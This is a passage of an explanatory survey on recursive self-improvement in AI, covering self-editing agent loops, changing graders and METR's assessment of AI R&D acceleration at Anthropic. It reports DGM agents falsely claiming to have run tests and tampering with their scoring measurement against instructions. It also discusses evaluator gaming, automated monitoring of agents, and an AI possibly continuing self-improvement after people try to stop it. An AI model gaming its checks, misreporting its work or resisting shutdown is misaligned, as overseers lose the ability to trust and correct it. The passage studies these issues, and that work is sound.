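Surveys that examine the methods and results of the same research, instead of counting tests, reach compatible conclusions. In a September preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. They don't think existing studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. In July, Ren and colleagues had reported growing evidence of substantial gains. They asked researchers to test whether those gains compound over a system's lifetime, using fixed budgets, held-out tasks and checks on problems the system could already solve.

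The census supports the first part of that conclusion most strongly. In all but 4 of the 90 studies, the system keeps at least some changes for later tasks or rounds, and most studies test the result on more than the development tasks. Retained gains can still fade. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites work in which early gains reversed or a system kept its behaviour but lost the knowledge behind it. There is much less evidence for improver gains. The census gives no count for compounding, because showing it requires a series of swap tests and few studies have run even one.

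This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the surveys draw on many of the same papers, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng built their list of items partly from the criteria of Wu, Xu and colleagues. But the case for swap tests depends on the fact that the improver and the system change together, not on how many surveys agree. The same reasoning applies outside software. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots and other embodied systems, also requires larger later gains from shared starting points, with matched resources and independent tests.

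A broader survey suggests the pattern extends well beyond the 114 studies. Chen, Wang and Qu mapped 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them concern what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Usually an automatic signal guides the changes and people check the outcome. The map is rough because they sorted papers mainly by keywords in titles and abstracts, and one person made the corrections. It also includes AI companies' work only if it was published, so it may omit some of the most advanced systems.

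## Who sets the objective

People control the fixed, external evaluator that Chen, Wang and Qu found in nearly all published work, and they usually also choose the tasks, the rule for keeping changes, the budget and when to stop. The classical seed AI didn't choose its final goal, so a system could have its goal set by people and still be a seed AI. A better test is whether the system itself decides that improvement is worth the effort, since a seed AI would pursue improvement without being told to. In today's loops people have made that decision in advance, which gives some force to the argument that these systems are just optimizers, however thoroughly they rewrite themselves.

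### Which parts each system can change

In the table, "system" marks a part that changes through the system's own output, and "people" marks a part that researchers chose and the system can't alter.

| Part | DGM | Hyperagents | AIDE² | SEAL | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | People | People | People | People | System, within three kinds that people defined |
| Solver | System (scaffold) | System (scaffold) | System (scaffold) | System (weights) | System (weights) |
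| Improver | System, except the step that picks what to change | System (scaffold) | People | System writes the data; people wrote the training program | System writes the exercises; people wrote the training program |
| Evaluator | People | People | People | People | People (a Python interpreter) |
| Selection rule | People | People, except in one trial | People | People | People (the reward formula) |
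| Budget | People | People | People | People | People |
| Stopping point | People | People | People | People | People |

People also supplied every base model. In all five systems, the solver changes but the evaluator, budget and stopping point stay fixed.

In AIDE², the research agent decides which of its solutions to develop next and which to submit. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* counts the code for these decisions as editable, but the choice between one research agent and the next follows a fixed rule.

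Zhang, Zhao and colleagues are the most explicit about what Hyperagents can change. A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, and how often it calls the base model, within a time limit for each round. It can't change the evaluator, the task data, the model or the number of rounds. They say they fix these for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. These are experimental design choices, and other researchers could make different ones.

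They also point out that every working system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware. Even a seed AI would start on a computer it didn't choose, so counting the rows marked "people" can't show whether a system is one. It matters more which parts are fixed and what the system does with the rest. For example, a hyperagent has information about how many rounds remain and can plan its work within that budget, though it can't extend it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues observed ambitious redesigns early in a run and small refinements late, although nobody had specified that pattern.

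### A trial of an editable selection rule

In one preliminary experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for selecting parent agents. Each run began with random selection, which the newest agent in the archive could replace with its own rule. The table compares this version with two fixed rules, over five runs each. The score is the average of the paper-review and robotics test scores, which was 0.030 for the starting agent.

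| Selection rule | Test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Written by the researchers | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. If the order is real, the agents found something better than chance but not as good as the researchers' rule.

In every run, the agents soon arrived at a version of the "upper confidence bound" method, which adds a bonus for agents that have had few children:

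priority = score + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of children in the whole archive, n is the number this agent has had, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 0.2 and the archive holds 50 children. An agent that scores 0.6 and has had nine children gets a priority of 0.73, while one that scores 0.4 and has had none gets 0.80, so the lower-scoring agent is selected next. This method was published in 2002 and is now standard, so the base model probably reproduced it from its training data. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recent success, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect this complexity made the rules fragile.

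The design of the trial may also have limited how much the selection rules could improve. An agent's score depends only on how well it does the tasks, so writing a better selection rule doesn't raise it. The newest agent's rule takes effect whether that agent is good or bad. The rules could therefore improve only as far as the base model's existing knowledge of selection rules allowed. The trial gave the system more control over how to pursue its objective, but every rule still used scores from the researchers' evaluator, so the system had no control over the objective itself.

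### The case against calling these loops seed AIs

The argument from fixed objectives is that an agent can't keep improving indefinitely against the same benchmark. A benchmark is a finite set of tasks, so its score has a maximum. As an agent approaches that maximum, fewer changes can raise its score, and at the maximum none can. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far, so after a perfect grade it would reject every further rewrite. The DGM picks parents only from agents that still fail some task, so it would never build on a perfect agent. Neither system would look for a harder benchmark, because neither has further improvement as a goal. People have to supply the next test, as researchers did when they moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, whereas a seed AI is supposed to keep improving without them.

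Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that improvement in Hyperagents levels off within a few hundred rounds, and they suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the reason. But the base model was also frozen, which may itself limit improvement, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a stalled system harder tasks. If it then started improving again, the old tasks were probably the limit. If it stayed stuck despite plenty of room to improve, the model or the search would be the more likely cause.

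### A goal from outside and improvement as a means

The second half of the argument is less convincing, because it would exclude the classical designs too. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine modifies itself as thoroughly as any design in the earlier literature, but people define its reward, and it has to justify every rewrite by that reward.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI with almost any final goal has a reason to become more intelligent, since intelligence helps it achieve the goal. It also has a reason to keep that goal, since a later version with a different goal would do less to achieve the original. On this view, an AI may try to improve itself without valuing self-improvement for its own sake.

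People can set an AI's goal and leave the AI to work out whether improving itself would help. Suppose they tell it to prove as many theorems as it can in 1,000 hours, and it proves one an hour. If it could spend the first 100 hours improving itself and then prove 1.5 an hour, it would prove 900 × 1.5 = 1,350 theorems instead of 1,000, so it should improve itself. If it had only 200 hours, the same investment would leave it with 150 theorems instead of 200, so it should start proving theorems right away.

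Saturation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of system either. A system stops when it finishes its goal, whoever set it. If people asked for proofs of 1,000 listed theorems, even a seed AI would have no further use for improvement once it had proved them all. A team could also give an ordinary optimization loop an objective with no known maximum, such as finding ever larger prime numbers, and that objective would always leave it room to improve.

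The only part of the argument that remains is a difference in who does the reasoning. In the theorem example, the AI itself reasons from its goal to the decision to improve. In today's loops, researchers reasoned that a better scaffold would solve more tasks, then wrote a control program that requires an edit in every round. The initial hyperagent is instructed to modify any part of its code. SEAL's model writes a self-edit because a program prompts it for one with each passage. Neither has to consider whether the change is worth the resources it uses.

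This suggests a more useful distinction, between systems that decide for themselves that they should improve and how, and systems that leave some of this to people. This distinction is also a matter of degree. In the DGM, people decide that the agent should improve, o1 decides what to change, and the agent works out how to change it. A hyperagent decides both what to change and how. The original argument would put the two in the same category because their objectives are equally fixed, but the hyperagent does more of what a seed AI would have to do. Live-SWE-agent is closer to a seed AI in another respect, since it writes tools to help it finish a task it is already working on.

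To test for the missing decision, researchers could give an agent access to its own code and a list of tasks, without telling it to improve itself, and vary the length of the list. If a new tool takes ten hours to build and saves a minute per task, it saves time overall only after 600 tasks. An agent that treats improvement as a means should build the tool for a list of 5,000 tasks but not for a list of 50. The five systems in the table can't be tested this way as they stand, because people have built the decision into each of them.

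Who orders the edits matters more for control than for whether gains compound. A control program that orders an edit every hour could drive compounding gains just as well as an AI that chooses to make each edit, since the ratio of successive gains, r, can be above 1 in both cases. People can stop a loop by ending the program that orders the edits, but an AI that had concluded that improvement serves its goal might have a reason to keep going.

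### Tasks that a system sets for itself

Researchers who study open-endedness instead look for systems that keep inventing new and increasingly complex things, in the words of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, "without a fixed objective or predefined end". On this view, unbounded progress requires new tasks, because a system can exhaust any fixed set. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues name the fixed set of tasks as a limit on their own work, Hyperagents, and propose generating new tasks to match the system's growing ability.

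The DGM paper also calls its system open-ended, but it is referring to the system's archive of earlier agents. The system's benchmark never changes, so it doesn't meet the stricter definition. Absolute Zero comes closer because it writes its own exercises, but people wrote the formula that rewards an exercise for being neither trivial nor impossible. Other systems use a language model as a substitute for human taste to judge which new tasks are interesting, but people still choose what makes a task good.

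*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) tested changing tasks in a small experiment on robot rewards. As in *Hyperagents*, the search used walking and the held-out test was jumping. In five of the ten searches, an obstacle in the robot's path grew as the search went on. All five produced an agent whose reward function taught the robot to jump, compared with three of the five searches with an unchanging task, and the average score was 0.365 instead of 0.306. This is encouraging, but a split at least this favourable would occur about 22% of the time even if the obstacle made no difference. The researchers designed the sequence of obstacles, so the system wasn't setting its own tasks.

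Self-set tasks are necessary only where the existing tasks would otherwise run out, and they are not sufficient for a seed AI. Natural selection has no objective or final task, and species keep creating new problems for one another, yet Yudkowsky classed it as only weakly self-improving. Similarly, an AI system could invent new tasks forever while its improver never gets better. Open-endedness affects how long progress can last, but whether the improver gets better has to be shown separately.

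### Graders that change under a fixed reference

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) takes its name from the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. It is mainly meant to let graders improve along with the agents they grade, which is useful for work such as writing scientific papers, where no automatic test can measure the quality of the result. The system's search method comes from the HGM, and each version in its archive contains a solver, a grader and an improver that can edit all three. The grading procedure has five steps.

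1. The control program freezes one grader, such as an agent that reviews papers. That grader scores every solver for a period called an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the improver produces new graders. The control program tests them on a fixed set of examples that people have already judged, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new grader replaces the old one only if it does better on those examples.
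4. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old grader. It keeps the others, such as the results of automated tests.
5. The search continues, and the program regrades old work only when it returns to it.

In step 3, the program compares graders using a cautious estimate of each one's success rate, the fifth percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S and F count correct and incorrect judgments. Simple success rates would favour graders that got lucky on a few examples. With this estimate, a grader with 8 correct out of 10 gets about 0.53 and ranks below one with 70 out of 100, which gets about 0.62. A new grader can still be worse than the one it replaces, by as much as 2η if each estimate is within η of the grader's true score.

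Regrading could require many extra evaluations, so the epochs grow longer. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, regrading everything at every checkpoint adds at most twice the original number of evaluations in total. The old scores must be erased for the new grader to have much effect. When Iacob and colleagues kept them, replacing the grader barely changed the ranking of the agents.

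On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the RQGM's best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks. The best agent from a version of Hyperagents that uses the HGM's search and keeps its graders fixed solved 75.0%. The difference is two tasks in every 28, and each system ran only one search. Some of the difference may come from having a code reviewer as well as tests, rather than from replacing the reviewer. On mathematical proofs, the RQGM's best agent averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had designed. Without the RQGM's own grader on the panel, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the RQGM's agent no longer led.

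The RQGM can change its graders, but it always compares them against the same human-judged examples. This moves the fixed objective from judging papers to judging the graders that review them. A grader that matched every human judgment in the set would have nothing left to learn from it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may impose a ceiling, and they add a second objective to get past it.

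That second objective addresses a bias in the comparison system's reviewer, which accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In the RQGM, each new reviewer therefore also earned credit for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds, although conferences had accepted half of the human papers in the set. The system found this reviewer, but the researchers decided that the rates should match. Equal rates are correct only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody checked.

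Many other studies tie their graders less closely to an outside reference. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that in 20 of the 90 studies in their main results, the system's own judgment helped guide the loop. In 14 of the 90, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those 14 papers reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. Those 8 may have had one, but unless a paper reports it, a reader can't tell whether the work got better or the grading got easier.

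### When the criterion changes

The RQGM's paper-writing results show how large this effect can be. Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers judge papers by two AI writers, one from the system with fixed graders and one from the RQGM, after searches of about equal cost. The table shows the percentage of papers each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Fixed-grader writer | RQGM writer |
|---|---|---|
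| Prompt that people wrote | 1 | 2 |
| Reviewer from Hyperagents | 12 | 43 |
| Reviewer from the fixed-grader system | 64 | 81 |
| Reviewer from the RQGM | 10 | 29 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 |

All four reviewers preferred the RQGM's writer, though the first did so by only one point. Its average was still higher without the RQGM's own reviewer, at 42% compared with about 26%. But every reviewer was an AI system, so the writer may partly have learned what AI reviewers like.

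Now imagine a loop that starts with the first writer and the Hyperagents reviewer, and ends with the second writer and the reviewer from the fixed-grader system. Its reported acceptance rate would rise from 12% to 81%, a gain of 69 points. Write J₁ and J₂ for the two reviewers' acceptance rates, and x₁ and x₂ for the two sets of papers. The gain then splits into two parts:

J₂(x₂) − J₁(x₁) = [J₂(x₂) − J₂(x₁)] + [J₂(x₁) − J₁(x₁)]

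Of the 69 points in the table, only 17 come from the papers, and the other 52 come from switching to a more lenient reviewer. Scores from different rounds are no longer comparable because they don't measure the same thing.

Regrading the old papers with the new reviewer solves part of the problem by putting both sets on one scale, but the measured improvement still depends on which reviewer is used. Under the first reviewer, it would have been 31 points instead of 17. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that a fixed reference like the RQGM's makes the graders comparable with one another, but not the work they grade. Comparing the work requires applying the same test to the work from every round.

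### Agents that build their own tests

Even a loop with a stable criterion needs a way to measure it, and people usually build that too. *EvalResearchBench*, from October 2026, tests whether agents could build it instead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave each of nine AI agents three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for trial runs. Each agent had to build an automatically graded test of at least 100 questions that was cheap to run and would rate AI models as established benchmarks do. The researchers then froze each test and ran it on 13 models, 9 of which the agent had been unable to try. They compared the results with 14 benchmarks in coding, office work and reasoning, 8 of which had also been hidden from the agent.

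The main measure is the share of model pairs that a test ranks in the same order as the benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%, and the best possible result is about 91% because the benchmarks disagree with one another.

| Test | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Best agent-built test (Grok 4.7) | 74.9% |
| Second-best (Kimi K3) | 74.6% |
| Random sample of public questions, with quotas that people set | 68.3% |
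| Lowest of the eight tests that ran in full | 63.3% |

The best agents got about 60% of the way from guessing to the ceiling, and the random sample got about 45%. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the tests on identical models, only four of the eight beat the random sample on this measure. Agents found and repaired many faults in their trial runs, but some of the finished tests cut off answers or let a few questions dominate the result. One agent's test ran out of budget before rating all the models. Each agent had only one attempt, so their ranking is uncertain.

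These tests would probably be less reliable in a self-improving loop than the table suggests, because the 13 models differ widely, while successive versions of an agent may differ by a single tool. If a test ordered such versions correctly 75% of the time, and one proposal in five were a real improvement, the loop would accept 75% of the good proposals and 25% of the bad ones, so only 43% of the accepted changes would be improvements. At 91% accuracy, the share would be 72%.

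Higher scores on EvalResearchBench would make it easier to run loops in new fields without people designing every test, but they wouldn't show that agents can choose their own objectives. The agents were trying to reproduce the results of benchmarks that people had already chosen, and the researchers graded them on how well they did.

### What it means when a system games its objective

Some behaviour looks as if a system has replaced its objective with one of its own. The clearest example among these systems is in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account of the DGM by the company that developed it with a university laboratory. It reports that agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run. The researchers then ran a separate experiment whose objective was to reduce these false claims. Many of the resulting changes addressed the problem, but in some cases an agent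 raised its score by interfering with the measurement, despite an explicit instruction not to. One agent reached a perfect score this way, which the researchers caught because they had a record of every edit.

The score was supposed to measure whether agents described their work truthfully, and interfering with the measurement didn't make them more truthful. This is the same failure as deleting the tests in the invented coding example. A loop that selects edits only by score can't distinguish such an edit from a real improvement, and will build on either.

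The agent's edit also isn't evidence that it chose its own goal. The researchers had chosen the measure, and the edit raised it, but the measure didn't fully capture what they wanted. Ignoring an instruction is a serious failure of control, but a language model can do that without having an aim of its own. Better evidence would be a system that kept pursuing some other goal across different objectives, even when this lowered its score. The rate of gaming can also change without anyone selecting for it, as it did over AIDE²'s main run, which suggests that the rate depends partly on ordinary details of the scaffold.

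The episode supports keeping the evaluator out of the system's reach, as Hyperagents does. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that hiding the final test tasks prevents agents from learning the answers, but agents can still game the scores that guide the search. Giving a system control over its evaluator would remove one difference between these loops and a fully self-directed AI, but it would make the system's reported progress much harder to trust.

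## Observations from inside AI companies

A research team can run any of these loops by itself. AI companies also run a larger, slower loop, in which a finished model helps staff build its successor. Each round takes months and produces a new base model, which an agent can't get by rewriting its scaffold. Most public information about this loop comes from the companies.

### A 1% saving in training time

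Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and has measured its effect on training the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. AlphaEvolve searches for better programs in much the same way as the DGM, with Google's language model Gemini proposing the edits. Unlike the DGM, it doesn't edit itself, but works on whatever program and scoring function people give it.

One of these programs was part of a kernel for multiplying matrices, an operation used constantly in training neural networks. The kernel has to cut large matrices into pieces that fit on a chip, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the pieces. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

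The gap between the two figures implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved no more than that. The 1% saving is also small compared with ordinary progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the algorithms for a model's main training run become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress.

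A Gemini model trained with 1% more computation would hardly be better at proposing kernels, so this feedback has almost no effect. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said each turn of the loop took months. But the 1% doesn't include the engineering time saved. According to the researchers, tuning a kernel like this used to take months of engineering work, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. Similar savings across a whole company could matter far more, and the companies' own figures are mostly about labour.

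### How much of the work AI does

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI. All of them are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Definition | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code | The share of code accepted into the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | The share of work in which Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
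| OpenAI | "Automated research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Achieved, according to OpenAI, in September 2026 |

The 26% is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude "leads", which is AL4 on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the measured work but had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

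None of these figures measures speed. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from work in which Claude assists. The share of merged code is even harder to interpret. An 80% share means five times as much code if people still write as much as they used to, but it might save no time if checking Claude's code takes as long as writing it did.

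The volume of code is somewhat more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

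In a simple model where research depends equally on code and on everything else, eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output if the rest stays the same. But if AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. Doubling a researcher's output also doesn't double the company's progress if experiments still have to wait for chips.

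### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

To measure progress, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and analysed internal data on staffing, training compute and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those that a program or a language model can grade) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

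The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's alternative methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR also considered whether the baseline might be too low. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, or progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

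The unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's technical report on that model, put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The results from public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from earlier in 2026, with no change in the underlying pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. They do make it less likely, but they add only a few data points.

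### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant and rarely through fully autonomous contributions.

Anthropic staff's own estimates of the benefit were far higher. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey for its small sample and framing, among other things.

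Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the overall acceleration could be only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort by weighting each input by its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers become 12 times as productive and computing power stays the same, total effort rises by a factor of 12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3. The formula is meant for gradual changes, so this calculation only illustrates how a large increase in each employee's productivity can produce a much smaller increase in the company's total research effort.

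Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the redactions include most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

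More disclosure might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is best treated as an informed guess, but it deserves some weight because METR's researchers saw the data and, according to thezvi, had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

### Why the estimates disagree

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. According to thezvi, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A few weeks later, METR estimated the speed-up at about two times.

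| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Research with and without the speed-up that AI causes | At least 1.5, but no sustained 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Recent and earlier progress, whatever the cause, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR, benchmark trend | Progress since October 2025 and before, whatever the cause | 1.9 |
| METR, overall judgement | Progress in October 2026 and from March 2024 to October 2025, whatever the cause | About 2 |
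| Staff polls | An employee's work with and without AI | About 12 |

Most of the apparent conflict between the Opus 5.5 card and METR comes from different definitions. METR's figure of two covers acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8. Alternatively, the pace without the extra help from AI would be 1.2, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. Both estimates of AI's effect are above the card's minimum of 1.5 and below the threshold of 2.

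The choice of baseline could reverse that result. METR compares the present with a period in which Anthropic's staff already used AI. If AI was making research 10% faster then, the speed-up compared with having no AI at all would now be about 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 2.0, right at the threshold. The dates also matter because METR's data run to October and include models that finished training after the August report.

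There is also disagreement over how to describe a figure so close to 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2, with the caveat that the true value might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The uncertainty is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the public statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was firmer than the private estimate supported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

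McCandlish has promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy. The analysis would be most useful if it separated the speed-up caused by AI from the rest and stated the baseline.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether an acceleration caused by AI would continue if a company stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" because its meaning varies so much, as two of them explain in a July note for METR (2026).

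Their basic loop has three links. Research effort produces more efficient algorithms, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research effort > 1

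The first term already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. With invented values of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.6, which is below 1, so the feedback is too weak. Requiring the product to exceed 1 is a more detailed version of the earlier condition that r, the ratio of successive gains, must exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product reaches 1 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At 9% a point, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the 4 times needed to reach the threshold.

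Two of the authors call this calibration very loose and a first draft. It rests partly on self-reports, which METR found hard to interpret. They also think the return has been rising, so an average since the launch of coding agents may be too low for late 2026. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

This is compatible with METR's result, and the paper's lead author works at METR. A company can improve its models twice as fast as before while its feedback remains too weak to sustain itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing, and Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if that growth stopped. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin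 before anyone sees an acceleration.

METR's trend also has only one change of slope, around October 2025. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, the rate of progress has doubled, but compounding would require the rate to keep rising, to 30 and then 40. A single year of data after the change is too little to tell which is happening. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times and isn't confident in this conclusion.

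Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that models will become central to their own development, but that progress will be closer to linear because adding agents and computation to a problem brings more and more repetition and waste. AlphaEvolve's kernel supports a version of this argument, since speeding up one part of training still leaves the other parts limiting the overall speed.

Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. They also warn that AI may improve quickly at tasks that can be scored easily and reliably, including optimizing algorithms, without improving as much at other economically valuable work. METR's estimate has the same limitation because it covers only well-specified tasks.

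Anthropic's polls provide a crude swap test. Staff reported about twice as large a productivity gain from the newest internal model as they had from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, but they were working on different problems by then and judging their own output. A more careful test could randomly assign an older or a newer model to teams doing similar research with the same computing budget, and have people who don't know which model each team used grade the results. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the newer model's advantage over the older one grows.

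### What people still decide

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not yet reached that point. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research institute RAND, concludes that no disclosed system in the industry sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The limit to disclosed systems is important because Anthropic had three unreleased models that only its staff and METR knew much about.

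People therefore still choose the goals. When OpenAI announced its research intern, it also said that "people still set our research priorities". In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

People also decide how much computing power each project gets, which may be their strongest control, because no successor can be built without a large training run. But Sarma and colleagues point out that companies don't systematically report how much computation goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. If AI systems begin to supply most of the ideas, people could still allocate computing power but have less and less influence over how it is used.

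People also decide when to release models and how quickly to develop new ones. Anthropic kept its three newest models internal while using them for research, so holding back a release doesn't stop a model from contributing to its successor. Pausing the successor's training would stop the model from contributing to that successor. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. That would require managers to still be able to stop or delay a training run, and nothing in METR's public findings suggests that they can't.

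Control over agents' individual actions already depends largely on machines. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. People at Anthropic still decide whether to build a successor and what it is for, but they see very little of the work that goes into building it.

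## What the evidence says about the 2008 debate over a local intelligence explosion

In November 2008 Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and Yudkowsky both wrote. UberTool makes tools that help it make better tools, and it keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. An AI company that uses unreleased models to develop their successors somewhat resembles UberTool, although it sells products along the way. This means the arguments that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged over the following weeks can be compared with a real case.

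### Three questions in one debate

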